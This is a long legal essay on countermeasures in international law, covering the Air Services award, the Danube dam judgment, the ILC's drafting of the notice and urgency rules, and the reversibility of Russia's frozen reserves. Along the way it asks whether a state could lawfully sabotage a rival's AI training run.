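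The result was also a compromise. The United States had wanted Pan Am to fly throughout the arbitration, but the agreement allowed the airline 95 flights in each direction, enough to operate on half the days between the start of the dispute and 10 December. According to Damrosch, Pan Am gained nothing from this in practice. France avoided the ban on Air France, and both governments got a decision within five months. Had the Board grounded Air France without warning, France would have had no deadline to negotiate against, and the United States would have had less to offer in return for an agreement.

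This use of a countermeasure does not fit neatly into Article 49, because the United States threatened the ban at least partly to obtain a quick arbitration. A tribunal could treat that as a step towards compliance, as these arbitrators in effect did. They upheld the measure although they were unsure whether the United States intended it as simple reciprocity, pressure for a faster settlement, or an example to other countries that had "to some degree the character of a sanction".

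### Strong states and small breaches

The obvious criticism of the award is that it favours strong states. A state with many treaties can always say that a small breach threatens a general policy, whereas a state with a single air agreement may have only its own losses to cite. A strong state also has more to withhold, and the phrase "clearly disproportionate" allows it a wide range of responses. The ILC acknowledged that inequality between states makes countermeasures easier to abuse. Some developing countries opposed including them in the articles at all, partly because, as Chatham House recounts, they thought countermeasures favoured "more powerful States".

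American practice gives some support to this worry. In a dispute with the Netherlands in 1974 and 1975, the United States adopted a new interpretation of a standard treaty clause and used it as a basis for retaliation. Damrosch, who was not hostile to the American position, thought a tribunal might well have rejected that interpretation. In 1979 Congress enacted a statutory power modelled on Part 213. The Senate committee responsible cited the Air Services award and praised retaliation as a "persuasive deterrent" to foreign restrictions. Article 49 does not recognise deterring future breaches as a purpose of countermeasures.

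One argument against a stricter rule is that it would leave many small breaches unanswered. The law of treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty only after a "material" breach, and France denied that its refusal was serious enough to qualify. If the United States had also had to wait for arbitration before taking countermeasures, it could have done little except negotiate while Pan Am's flights to Paris remained suspended. Lord McNair, a British expert on treaties, noted that states commonly answer minor breaches by suspending the corresponding provision, though he found little authority on the legal status of the practice. The arbitrators also thought that states might accept arbitration clauses more readily if they could still take countermeasures until a tribunal was in place.

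These are good reasons to allow countermeasures during negotiations, but they do not require such a loose test of proportionality. A rule requiring closer equivalence would still have let the United States withhold a comparable air service from France. It could also take account of a principle's practical effects beyond the immediate losses, as Reuter proposed. The ICJ adopted stricter wording in 1997, and the ILC followed it in Article 51.

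## The Danube dam judgment of 1997 and the test of proportionality

The International Court of Justice's stricter wording comes from a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build them together. Hungary abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own side. In *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), the court found that Hungary had breached the treaty, but still held the diversion unlawful because it was not proportionate to the injury Czechoslovakia had suffered.

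### The treaty and the abandoned works

Under the 1977 treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia, a dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would divert most of the Danube into a canal on Czechoslovak territory. The canal would feed a large hydroelectric plant at Gabčíkovo and then rejoin the river. A second dam at Nagymaros, further downstream in Hungary, would generate more electricity and even out the surges of water from Gabčíkovo, which was to run mainly at times of peak demand. The two states would share the costs and electricity equally, own the main works jointly and run them as a "single and indivisible operational system". Hungary would control the sluices at Dunakiliti, so Czechoslovakia could not run the system alone.

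Many Hungarians came to fear that the project would damage the river's wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. By the spring of 1989, the dam at Dunakiliti was 90 per cent complete and the one at Gabčíkovo 85 per cent. In May, three months after agreeing to speed the project up, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros. It suspended work at Dunakiliti in July and abandoned Nagymaros in October.

Hungary argued that ecological necessity excused its abandonment of the works. The judges agreed that a state has an essential interest in its natural environment, but they found that the dangers were uncertain and mostly long-term. They held that a state pleading necessity must show that a grave and imminent peril exists, not just that one is possible. They also thought Hungary could have protected itself in other ways, such as by treating river water before supplying it to Budapest. By fourteen votes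 to one, they found that Hungary had not been entitled to abandon the works.

### The diversion of October 1992

Czechoslovakia protested immediately and repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. On 30 October 1989 it warned that if Hungary refused, it would start a "provisional, substitute project" on its own territory. The next year Hungary learned of seven possible designs, of which only Variant C could go ahead without its cooperation. Variant C involved damming the Danube at Čunovo, about 10 kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti, where both banks were in Czechoslovakia.

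The Slovak prime minister told Hungary in July 1991 that the work would go ahead, and construction at Čunovo began in November. The two governments kept talking, but Hungary wanted construction to stop while experts studied the project, and Czechoslovakia refused. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated. In August Czechoslovakia told the Danube Commission, an international body, when and exactly where it would begin cutting off the river.

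Workers began closing the riverbed on 23 October 1992. Over the next four days they dammed the Danube with large stones reinforced with concrete, diverting between 80 and 90 per cent of its water into the canal. Czechoslovakia split up two months later, and Slovakia took over the project and the dispute. In 1993 Hungary and Slovakia jointly asked the ICJ to decide it.

### The conditions in order

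Slovakia mainly argued that Variant C carried out the treaty as closely as Hungary's refusal allowed. The judges answered that one state could not carry out a joint project alone. Slovakia also argued that Czechoslovakia had been obliged to limit its losses. The judges replied that such a duty might affect how much compensation a state can claim, but could not justify an otherwise wrongful act.

Slovakia called the diversion of the Danube a countermeasure only as a fallback argument. The International Court of Justice considered the argument anyway, because Czechoslovakia had clearly been responding to Hungary's conduct. A state that secretly sabotaged a training run, and called it a countermeasure only after being caught, might take encouragement from this, but it would lack the three years of diplomatic notes that connected the dam at Čunovo to Hungary's breach. It would have to prove the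 connection some other way, probably from its own files.

The judges began with the requirements that a countermeasure respond to a prior wrongful act and be directed against the state that committed it. Czechoslovakia met both. It also met the requirement of a prior demand, because it had called on Hungary "on many occasions" to resume work. The judges did not mention any separate duty to give notice of the countermeasure or offer to negotiate. Czechoslovakia had done both anyway, although it would not stop building during the talks.

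The diversion failed the next condition, proportionality, so the judges saw no need to decide whether it met another condition, that a countermeasure must aim to induce the other state to comply and "must therefore be reversible". They did not explain why this aim requires reversibility, but the responsible state has more reason to comply if compliance will restore what it has lost. The judges also did not say whether the suspension of the obligation or its practical effects must be reversible, a question that arose again in the debate over Russia's frozen reserves.

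It would have been hard to decide whether Variant C was reversible. Slovakia called it provisional, but by 1997 the Gabčíkovo plant had been running for nearly five years. The judges thought it would be "out of touch with reality" to order the works at Čunovo demolished if they could serve the treaty's aims. They held that Hungary and Slovakia must operate the system jointly unless the two states agreed otherwise.

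### Why the diversion was disproportionate

The judges required a countermeasure's effects to be "commensurate with the injury suffered, taking account of the rights in question". The most important right was Hungary's right to a fair share of the Danube. In 1929 the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, had held that all states along a navigable river have an equal right to use it. The judges said modern law had strengthened this principle for uses other than navigation. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its "equitable and reasonable share". The diversion was also still affecting the ecology of the Szigetköz, the Hungarian plain beside the old riverbed.

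Slovakia replied that Hungary had agreed to almost the same diversion in 1977. The plan guaranteed the old riverbed only 50 cubic metres of water per second, or 200 when necessary in the growing season. The judges answered that Hungary had agreed to this only as part of a joint operation with shared benefits. Hungary broke the treaty by withdrawing, but it did not forfeit its basic right to a share of the river.

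This suggests that the amount of water was only part of the problem, although the judges did refer to a "diversion of this magnitude". Czechoslovakia had also taken sole control of the river's flow and used the water essentially for its own benefit. The ILC similarly says in *Countermeasures*, in general terms, that a state that breaks the law does not expose itself to every countermeasure, however severe. The reasoning about the river does not apply in exactly the same way to a rival's chips and data centres, because they are not a shared resource. But a saboteur could not argue that the rival had lost its rights over them by breaking some other rule.

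The judges acknowledged that Czechoslovakia had invested heavily, and that leaving the system unused would have led to considerable financial losses and possibly serious environmental problems. But they did not put figures on either side's losses, weigh them against each other, or say how much water Czechoslovakia could lawfully have diverted. The judgment therefore gives other states little guidance on where the limit of proportionality lies.

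The judges also did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Czechoslovakia could have terminated the treaty because of Hungary's breach, but the judges recognised that this would not have brought the project closer to completion. An injured state may therefore have no proportionate way to obtain what it was promised. This is a difficulty for governments that want to judge proportionality partly by what is needed to induce compliance. In 2009, arbitrators in a WTO dispute over American cotton subsidies also distinguished the two questions, saying that the aim of inducing compliance does not by itself show what level of countermeasures is permissible.

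A milder alternative can still count against a state that ignores it. When Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle challenged Mexico's tax, the arbitrators treated the ICJ's position as an authoritative statement of customary law. They found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued its aim through other measures that did not impair investors' protection.

The court in the Danube case found that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled to operate Variant C, but five of the fifteen judges voted against this finding. Judge Vereshchetin thought Variant C was a lawful countermeasure as long as Hungary persisted in its breach (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, 1997). Judge Parra-Aranguren did not think the diversion was wrongful in the first place (International Court of Justice, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, 1997). He argued that joint control made sense only if Hungary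 was willing to cooperate, and at the time Hungary would discuss nothing but ending the treaty.

Parra-Aranguren was right that a state cannot share control with a partner that refuses to take part. But even without Hungary's cooperation, Czechoslovakia could have left more water in the old riverbed and set aside some of the proceeds from the electricity for Hungary. That would have made the diversion easier to defend.

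Because the defence failed, Slovakia had to compensate Hungary for the damage the diversion caused, although Hungary had broken the treaty first. Hungary owed Slovakia compensation for abandoning the works. The judges suggested that the two states could settle by cancelling their claims against each other.

### "Commensurate" and Article 51

The Air Services arbitrators had accepted a countermeasure because it did not appear "clearly disproportionate". That wording favours the state taking the countermeasure when the comparison is uncertain. The International Court of Justice's term, "commensurate", requires the measure to match the injury at least roughly, so uncertainty is more likely to count against that state. But the Court did not say who has to prove proportionality. The diversion might well have failed the older test too, since taking more than four-fifths of a border river's water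 is so clearly excessive. The case therefore does not show how much the new wording matters when the excess is less obvious.

The ICJ cited the ILC's 1996 draft articles but did not adopt their wording on proportionality. The draft, which *Countermeasures* reprints, compared a countermeasure with the gravity of the wrongful act and its effects on the injured state, but did not mention the rights of the targeted state. The judges referred to the injury and the rights in question, but not to gravity. In 2001 the ILC combined the two versions in Article 51, which uses the ICJ's word "commensurate" and refers to injury, gravity and rights.

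Under Article 51, a tribunal compares the countermeasure primarily with the injury. In the Danube case, the injury would include the money Czechoslovakia had spent on the works and the electricity it could not generate. The tribunal must also take into account how serious the breach was. Hungary's breach was grave because it made it impossible to complete the system that the treaty described. Finally, the tribunal must consider the rights on both sides, which here were Czechoslovakia's right to the project it had been promised and Hungary's right to its share of the river.

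Article 51 does not say how much weight each factor has. The Danube case suggests that an important right of the responsible state can be decisive even when the breach is grave and the injury large. In the Air Services case, by contrast, looking beyond the financial losses helped the injured state, because the principle at stake made France's refusal more serious. A state planning a countermeasure must therefore consider which of its rival's rights the measure would override, as well as its own losses and the importance of the rule its rival broke.

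### Preparing a breach and committing one

The two states had asked the judges to rule separately on building Variant C and on putting it into operation. By nine votes to six, the judges found that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build it. Until October 1992 it had only carried out works on its own territory, and it could have abandoned them if the two states had reached an agreement. The judges distinguished between committing a wrongful act and preparing to commit one, and held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river.

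The ICJ's president, Stephen Schwebel, disagreed. He considered building Variant C inseparable from operating it, and thought the breach was already under way when Hungary terminated the treaty. His view is understandable, since Czechoslovakia was spending heavily on a dam and had refused repeated requests to stop. But the majority's approach gives a state the chance to change its mind before it breaks the law, and Czechoslovakia had said it was still willing to reach an agreement before it dammed the river.

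This distinction defeated one of Hungary's main arguments. On 19 May 1992, Hungary announced that it would terminate the treaty six days later, partly because of the work on Variant C. The International Court of Justice held that the termination was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty. Czechoslovakia did breach it five months later, as Hungary had predicted, but that did not make the termination valid. The judges added that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by breaking the treaty first.

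Countermeasures also depend on an actual breach, so a state acts unlawfully if it breaks an obligation in response to mere preparations. It may still protest, propose negotiations, or take unfriendly steps that break no rule. It may also prepare a countermeasure, as Czechoslovakia did for almost a year. By the same reasoning, a state could probably develop sabotage software on its own computers. Planting the software in a rival's data centre is harder to call mere preparation, because the judges relied partly on Czechoslovakia having stayed on its own territory.

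Whether a training run is a breach or only preparation for one depends on the rival's obligations. If a treaty prohibited runs above a certain size, starting one would be a breach. If the rival's only relevant duty were not to cause serious harm to other states, then buying chips, building a data centre and probably even training the model would be preparation. The injured state might argue that a finished model would make the harm unavoidable. The judges left some room for this argument, because they approved the construction at Čunovo only in so far as it did not "predetermine the final decision". But the rival could usually still stop the run, or finish it and decide not to use the model, as Czechoslovakia could have left its dam unfinished.

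## How the notice rule and the urgency exception were drafted, 1992 to 2001

In the Danube case, the ICJ said that an injured state must first call on the other state to comply, but did not mention a duty to announce the countermeasure itself. Members of the ILC argued for most of a decade about that duty and an exception for urgent cases, and included both in Article 52 in 2001. The final wording does not settle whether a state may skip the announcement only because advance warning would defeat its measure.

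### Arangio-Ruiz and the 1996 draft

As the ILC's special rapporteur on state responsibility from 1987 to 1996, Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz proposed the articles that the other members debated. He surveyed past practice and found that states nearly always made a demand before taking countermeasures, unless they were already in an open dispute. This is good evidence for a duty to demand compliance, but weaker evidence for a duty to announce a countermeasure, because a government can know about a complaint for months without knowing that another state is about to freeze its bank accounts.

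In 1992 the International Law Commission sent draft articles on countermeasures to its Drafting Committee. The committee produced a text on the conditions for taking countermeasures, but the Commission put off a decision on it. In 1994 members adopted the basic article on countermeasures only on the understanding that they might have to reopen it once they had agreed on the conditions.

The draft that the ILC sent to governments in 1996 divided countermeasures into two kinds. An injured state had to negotiate before taking full countermeasures, but it could take "interim measures of protection", a term from court procedure, during the talks. In urgent cases, a state therefore didn't have to wait for the negotiations to finish, provided that it took only protective steps.

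The 1996 draft also gave the target of countermeasures, but not the injured state, a right to take the dispute to arbitration. By 1999 most members thought this indefensible, and the ILC agreed to draft the conditions without it for the time being. That left the requirements to make a demand, give notice and negotiate as the main procedural checks on a state acting on its own judgment.

### Crawford's proposal of July 2000

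James Crawford, who replaced Arangio-Ruiz, called the relationship between seeking reparation and taking countermeasures the most controversial issue in the text. In 2000 he proposed that before taking countermeasures, an injured state should send a reasoned request for compliance, notify the other state of "the countermeasures it intends to take", and agree to negotiate in good faith. If the talks did not resolve the dispute within a reasonable time, the injured state could take the countermeasures. But from the date of the notification, it could provisionally take any countermeasures it needed to preserve its rights.

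Under this proposal, a state could act without waiting in urgent cases, but it still had to give notice. It could freeze assets on the day it notified the other government, and if it did both at the same moment, it would probably freeze the money before it could be moved. It could not take a measure that had to remain secret after it began.

Crawford gave his reasons on 25 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2645th meeting* (2000). He said that an injured state has to freeze assets straight away or it will not be able to freeze them at all, and that a state that missed its chance would be tempted to do something more extreme. He said the state could immediately forbid anyone to move the assets out of the country, then sequestrate them (take control of them without becoming their owner) if negotiations failed. It could never confiscate them, because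 confiscation is irreversible.

He also offered a much shorter alternative, in case members disliked the distinction between provisional and full countermeasures. It required only that the injured state had called on the other state to comply and that the other state had "failed or refused to do so". This version imposed no duty to notify or negotiate, so it needed no exception for urgency.

### The Drafting Committee's text of August 2000

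Members disagreed about the notice in particular. Some thought it premature before negotiations, and others thought it might be counterproductive to tell the other state exactly which countermeasures were coming. Several opposed including countermeasures in the articles at all. According to the record of the International Law Commission's *2647th meeting* (2000), one of them cited a warning from a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, that countermeasures were "a dangerous opening of the legal order to power".

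Crawford agreed to delete the duty to notify, but the Drafting Committee included a reworded version in the text it completed that August. The injured state had to notify the other state of "any decision to take countermeasures", and Article 52 has the same words. Read literally, these words require a government to announce that it will act, but not to say how. A state planning to sabotage a training run could send such a notice without mentioning computers, although the rival might guess the plan and make extra copies of its checkpoints.

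This literal reading is open to doubt. In the draft commentary of July 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) explained that the target should have a chance to reconsider its position "faced with the proposed countermeasures". A government cannot easily weigh the consequences of refusing to comply if it does not know what the countermeasures would be. A notice that gives no hint of the measure therefore fits the rule's wording better than its purpose.

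The committee's text also changed the urgency exception. A state could take "provisional and urgent countermeasures" without first notifying the other state or offering to negotiate if they were necessary to preserve its rights, but it still had to make the demand. It could not take any other countermeasures while the two states were negotiating in good faith and without undue delay.

### What governments objected to

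The International Law Commission published this text before debating it in full session, so that governments could comment again. Crawford's *Fourth report on State responsibility* (2001) lists their replies article by article.

The United Kingdom had the broadest objections. It said that existing international law did not recognise the duty to make a demand, the duty to give notice and offer talks, the ban on countermeasures during negotiations, or the duty to refrain from them while a court had the case. The United States raised the same objections, except to the demand. Japan objected to the offer of negotiations. Slovakia, whose predecessor Czechoslovakia had kept building its dam while negotiating with Hungary, objected to the ban on countermeasures during negotiations and to the rule on pending court cases. The British, American and Japanese governments would all have preferred to add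 a few lines to the article that excuses countermeasures rather than have a separate chapter of conditions.

Delegates had already made some of these arguments in the General Assembly's legal committee in late 2000. The UN Secretariat's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2001) summarises the debate without naming the speakers. Critics of the conditions relied on the Air Services award, which allowed countermeasures during negotiations. They said that a duty to offer talks would force the victim to use one method of settling the dispute, and might encourage states to break their obligations to make another state negotiate. They also said that there is little to negotiate about when a government is committing genocide.

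These are better arguments against making a state wait than against making it give notice. The United States had announced its measure against Air France in advance, so the award supports acting while talks continue but not acting without warning.

Other governments feared that strong states would abuse the rules. Mexico opposed regulating countermeasures at all because it thought this would tend to legitimise them. South Korea wanted a narrower exception for urgent cases, to prevent abuse. In the legal committee, some speakers called countermeasures an archaic idea that favoured powerful states and gave them a pretext for armed reprisals and other intervention. One concern was that a powerful state could use countermeasures to impose its preferred way of settling a dispute, which is roughly what France had accused the United States of doing in 1978.

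Delegates also criticized the exception directly. One commented that a state could easily call its countermeasures provisional, which would make the ordinary procedure meaningless. The proposed remedy was to delete the exception, so that injured states could not use it to avoid their duty to notify and negotiate. The worry is hard to dismiss, because the state that benefits from the exception decides whether its own case is urgent, and a court may never review that decision.

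### The compromise of 2001

As a compromise, the ILC deleted the ban on countermeasures during negotiations but kept the requirements to give notice and offer negotiations, despite objections from the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. A state now has to offer talks but need not wait for them to fail. The ILC also kept the urgency exception, but shortened "provisional and urgent countermeasures" to "urgent countermeasures".

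The old distinction between urgent and definitive countermeasures had few defenders by then. Several members had argued that so-called provisional countermeasures were full countermeasures in practice. According to the International Law Commission's meeting records, a member recalled in May 2001 that Crawford himself had admitted the distinction did not match existing international law.

The United States and France had wanted states to be able to take urgent countermeasures even when a case was pending before a court, but the ILC did not write this into the text. Article 52(2) lifts only the duties to notify and to offer negotiations, so an urgent measure is still subject to the rule on pending cases in Article 52(3). According to the United Nations record, a delegation told the legal committee after the ILC had adopted the articles that the rule on pending cases seemed incompatible with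 urgent measures, and that international law did not recognise the duty to notify and negotiate. The first objection has limited force because the rule applies only once the breach has ceased. It therefore mainly affects a state that wants to freeze assets to secure compensation, and that state can ask the court for a protective order instead.

### Why urgency does not excuse the demand

Both the 2000 text and Article 52 still require a state to demand compliance in urgent cases. When Crawford introduced his proposal, he said it was generally agreed that a state must call for compliance before taking countermeasures. He thought the difficulty was what should happen if the other state did not comply.

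The demand also burdens the injured state less than the notice does, because it reveals the state's complaint but not its plan to take countermeasures. The ILC pointed out that by the time a state considers countermeasures, it has usually complained already, often in long and detailed negotiations, and does not have to do so again.

A demand can still put the injured state at risk. Even if nobody has mentioned a freeze, a government that receives an unexpected claim for a large sum may move its money the same day. The ILC addressed this by accepting that the time between notice of the claim and the countermeasure "may be short", as long as the other state has "some opportunity to present a response". Article 52 does not include the requirement in Crawford's shorter alternative that the other state must have failed or refused to comply, so an injured state may not need to wait for a formal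 refusal. But an injured state that acts a minute after sending its demand has given the other state no real opportunity to respond.

Under Article 52, a state injured by a rival's AI project must at least say that it considers the training run unlawful and wants it to stop. The rival might respond by tightening its security, which would make sabotage harder, and the article contains no exception for that problem.

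### What an urgent measure may preserve

An urgent countermeasure must be "necessary to preserve" the injured state's rights. According to the ILC's commentary, these include its rights in the subject matter of the dispute and its right to take countermeasures.

Suppose a state unlawfully seizes a foreign ship, refuses to return it, and holds large deposits in banks in the ship's home country. The dispute is about the home country's right to get the ship back. The deposits are unrelated to the ship, but the home country could freeze them to put pressure on the state that took it. If that state withdraws the money first, the home country keeps its legal right to the ship but loses its best means of enforcing that right. If the urgency exception protected only rights in the ship, it would not cover the freeze.

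The International Law Commission explained the urgency exception by describing a state that refuses to end its breach or provide redress, and also tries to "immunize itself from countermeasures" by withdrawing its assets.

The ILC said only that temporary freezes, stay orders and similar measures "could" fall within the urgency exception, "depending on the circumstances". For example, a government cannot quickly move an office building it owns abroad, so a state that wants to block the building's sale would normally have time to give notice.

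### Surprise and urgency

Some measures work only if the target does not expect them, even when they are not urgent. Engineers who know that malware is coming can disconnect machines, search for intruders and store checkpoints offline. The malware may work just as well next month as today, but only if nobody warns the engineers.

The ILC's own example of freezing bank assets gives some support to the view that such measures count as urgent. The money disappears because its owner learns or guesses that a freeze is coming, not because time passes. On this view, a case is urgent when a warning would defeat the measure, which applies to malware as well as to a freeze. The ILC also said that the exception protects the right to take countermeasures, so a state can argue that notice destroys this right if it makes a countermeasure impossible. And since the ILC removed the word "provisional", nothing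 in Article 52(2) expressly limits the exception to measures that preserve the status quo.

The contrary view is that a measure is urgent only if the injured state would lose its rights by waiting. Article 52(2) requires a measure to be both urgent and necessary to preserve those rights. If a need for surprise made a measure urgent, any state could escape the duty to notify by choosing a covert measure over an open one, and the procedure would be as hollow as some delegates feared. The right to take countermeasures also does not entitle a state to any particular one. A state that could suspend chip deliveries to its rival still has an effective countermeasure after giving notice, even if it can no longer plant malware.

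The drafting history favours this narrower view. From 1996 onwards, the exception was meant to let a state protect its position while the two governments talked, and all the ILC's examples fit that purpose. Critics had attacked the word "provisional" because every countermeasure is supposed to be provisional. The ILC could have removed the word for that reason, so its removal does not prove that the ILC wanted to widen the exception.

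The bank example also fits the narrower view. Once a state has rejected a demand, it might withdraw its deposits at any hour, whether or not anyone announces a freeze, so the injured state has to act before it does. A state that has spent a year preparing malware for use against a run with six months left has time to make a demand, announce that it will take countermeasures, and try something else first.

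The wider view is most persuasive for a state with nothing else to withhold, such as a small country with no foreign deposits in its banks and no trade that its rival needs. That country might lose its right to take countermeasures if it had to announce the only one that would work. The ILC's explanation of "rights" gives it a respectable argument, but it would have to show that open measures could not succeed. A major power with large markets and many treaties would find that much harder to show. Some governments have since claimed a wider exception for cyber operations, but the 2001 text does not clearly provide one.

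A training run three days from completion could be urgent on either view, if finishing it would put the injured state's rights beyond recovery. The countermeasure would still have to preserve those rights. Interrupting the run would leave the dispute unresolved while the governments talked. Deleting every checkpoint would go further, because it would give the injured state what it wanted before the rival could respond.

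Neither view clearly excuses a state from giving notice after it has acted. When an injured state freezes a bank account, the owner finds out as soon as it tries to move the money, and the injured state then has no reason to hide the freeze. Article 52 does not expressly require notice after the event. But Crawford defended provisional measures as protection for the injured state during negotiations, and two governments cannot negotiate over a measure that only one of them knows about.

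## Russia's frozen reserves and the meaning of reversibility

The ILC's standard example of an urgent countermeasure was a bank freeze, which a government can impose and lift overnight. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and they have argued since about whether they may also spend the money on Ukraine. Much of the argument is about what exactly has to be reversible under Article 49(3). The answer matters even more for sabotage, because its damage can be harder to reverse than a loss of money.

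### The money and the plans for it

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition including all the G7 countries froze the reserves Russia kept abroad. Russia still owns them but cannot sell or use them, as Anton Moiseienko explains in Verfassungsblog's *Frozen Russian State Assets* (2025). About €210 billion is in the EU, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Reparations Linked Loan to Ukraine*, and most of the bonds that made up the reserves have since matured into cash. Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, holds nearly all of the EU's share. Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) puts its holding at €204 billion in September 2026.

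According to Hathaway, Mills and Poston's *War Reparations*, the United States and Canada have passed laws that permit seizure, but European officials judged it too legally risky. The EU has taken only the income from the reserves. Euroclear reinvests the cash, and Moiseienko argues that it owes Russia none of the earnings because its contracts with the central bank have expired or become invalid. By August 2026 Euroclear had passed €8 billion of these profits to the EU in five payments, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). The G7 agreed in October 2024 to lend Ukraine $50 billion and use the same income to repay the loan.

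In late 2025 the EU came close to using the principal of Russia's frozen reserves. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Reparations Loan Legal Analysis* (2025) describes a plan to lend Ukraine up to €210 billion from the cash at Euroclear and other institutions. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. To keep the money in place, the EU adopted a regulation on 12 December that prohibits any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets. Ordinary EU sanctions lapse unless all member states vote to renew them every six months, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this ban needs no such vote.

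The loan itself failed a week later. Belgium feared bearing the financial consequences if the plan went wrong, and EU leaders agreed to raise a conventional loan of €90 billion instead, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026). Russia's central bank has since challenged the December regulation before the EU's General Court. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026), a summit on 26 and 27 November ended without a deal, and the leaders will return to the question in December. The EU has still not confiscated any of the principal, but it has reserved the right to use the assets if Russia does not pay reparations.

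Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not directly injure most of the states that froze Russian reserves, such as Belgium and Japan. If these states need countermeasures to justify the freeze, they must rely on collective countermeasures, which the ILC left open in Article 54. In Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine*, Federica Paddeu lists Estonia, Ireland, Italy and Poland among the states that accept collective countermeasures, and Canada, China and France among those that oppose them. Canada and France still took part in the freeze. The reversibility problem would arise even if Ukraine itself held the money.

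### Two readings of Article 49(3)

Article 49(3) can be read as concerning only the suspended obligation. On this "obligation reading", a countermeasure satisfies the paragraph if the state can resume performing that obligation, whatever damage remains. The wording supports this reading because it refers to "the resumption of performance of the obligations in question". The paragraph's origin also supports it, since the ILC modelled it on a rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must do nothing in the meantime to prevent it from coming back into force. A treaty can come back into force even if companies have failed because of its suspension.

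On the effects reading, the state taking a countermeasure must also be able to undo its effects. In *Countermeasures*, the ILC asks for measures that are, where possible, "reversible in their effects in terms of future legal relations". Just Security's *How to Make Russia Pay to Rebuild Ukraine* relies on the words "reversible in their effects" to argue against confiscation. But the rest of the phrase suggests that the test concerns legal obligations, so the phrase does not settle which reading is right. Another passage of *Countermeasures* supports the effects reading better. There the ILC says that the aim is not to create "new situations which cannot be rectified" whatever the responsible state does.

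Neither reading works if applied strictly. A state that blows up a foreign embassy can resume its duty to protect embassies the next day, so the act would be reversible on the obligation reading. But when ILC members discussed the rule, they gave the destruction of an embassy as an example of something irreversible. The effects reading, in turn, would rule out some measures that ILC members treated as reversible, such as the suspension of landing rights. A suspension may bankrupt an airline, and restoring the rights later would not undo that harm.

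Paddeu therefore takes a middle position, arguing that a state must be able to revoke the measure and end the situation it created, but need not erase every consequence. This fits the ILC's examples better than either strict reading. It works well for a freeze or a flight ban, which lasts only as long as the government keeps it in force. It is harder to apply to destruction, which is immediate and leaves the government nothing to revoke.

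### A freeze, a loan and a confiscation

A freeze is reversible on any of these readings, because the governments can lift it and Russia can then use its reserves again. Russia will have lost the use of the money for years, but that is a lasting consequence of the same kind as the airline's lost revenue. It is harder to show reversibility for the profits already spent on Ukraine. Sceptics argued that state immunity must protect either both the reserves and the interest or neither. The EU answers that the profits never belonged to Russia, and if this is correct, there is nothing to reverse.

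A loan also satisfies the obligation reading, because Russia would keep its claim to the full amount. *Russian Assets Redux* (Buatte, 2025) described an earlier version, for €140 billion, as a swap of Russian cash for bonds that would leave Russia's legal interest in the final amount unchanged. On the effects reading, however, someone must be able to pay Russia the cash when it is entitled to it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) accepts that a loan can be temporary and reversible, but only insofar as Euroclear can repay Russia on first demand as soon as the sanctions end.

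That might be difficult if the sanctions ended before Russia had paid reparations, for instance under a peace deal. Euroclear would owe Russia the money, while Ukraine would not yet have to repay the loan. A defence of the plan on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the financial institutions could honour their commitments once Russia had stopped its aggression and paid, but this does not cover an early end to the sanctions. The loan's reversibility therefore depends on the guarantee behind it. Belgium wanted the other member states to share this risk, and Euroclear was still asking for "enforceable and timely payment arrangements" in November 2026.

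Confiscation goes further because it ends Russia's ownership. Its defenders can still rely on the obligation reading. In a 2023 report for the Renew Democracy Initiative, an American advocacy group, the lawyer Laurence Tribe and his co-authors argued that the countermeasure is the suspension of Russia's immunity, which governments could restore at any time, and that the reversibility requirement applies to the immunity, not the assets. This argument has the same flaw as the embassy example, since a state could restore the immunity and return nothing. Confiscation may also breach the rules against unlawful expropriation, and a state that keeps the property is still not complying with those rules.

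### Whether repayment makes confiscation reversible

A better defence of confiscation, which works within the effects reading, is that the assets are money. Chatham House argues that seizure is not necessarily irreversible, because the seizing state could in theory revoke it and repay the cash once Russia complied. Moiseienko reports the same argument, which distinguishes transferring funds from destroying a physical asset. A central bank has no reason to care which euros it gets back, so an equal sum would put it in almost the same position as before.

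Paddeu rejects compensation as a substitute for ending the measure. If a state cannot reverse the measure, the compensation it owes is reparation for an unlawful act, so its ability to pay cannot make the act lawful. Otherwise a state could burn down a warehouse and claim that the act was reversible because it could pay for a new one. This argument is convincing for a warehouse but less so for cash, because paying compensation is nearly the same as returning the money.

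For centuries states commonly seized assets as a reprisal to satisfy claims for compensation, but Paddeu finds no case since at least 1945 in which a state confiscated another's assets as a countermeasure. In the late twentieth century, few writers still accepted the practice, and only in narrow circumstances, such as enforcing an international court's award against a state that refused to pay. Crawford's refusal in 2000 to allow confiscation was therefore in line with most legal writing.

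Another objection is that confiscation is not temporary. Rebuilding Ukraine may cost almost three times what Euroclear holds for Russia. Suppose, then, that Russia owes €600 billion, and that governments confiscate €200 billion and give it to Ukraine. If Russia then agreed to pay, it would presumably pay only the remaining €400 billion. Nobody would return the first €200 billion, because it would already have paid off part of the debt. Governments could promise to return it once Russia had paid the whole €600 billion itself. But Ukraine would have spent the money by then, so governments would have to find it elsewhere, and the confiscation would in effect have been a loan.

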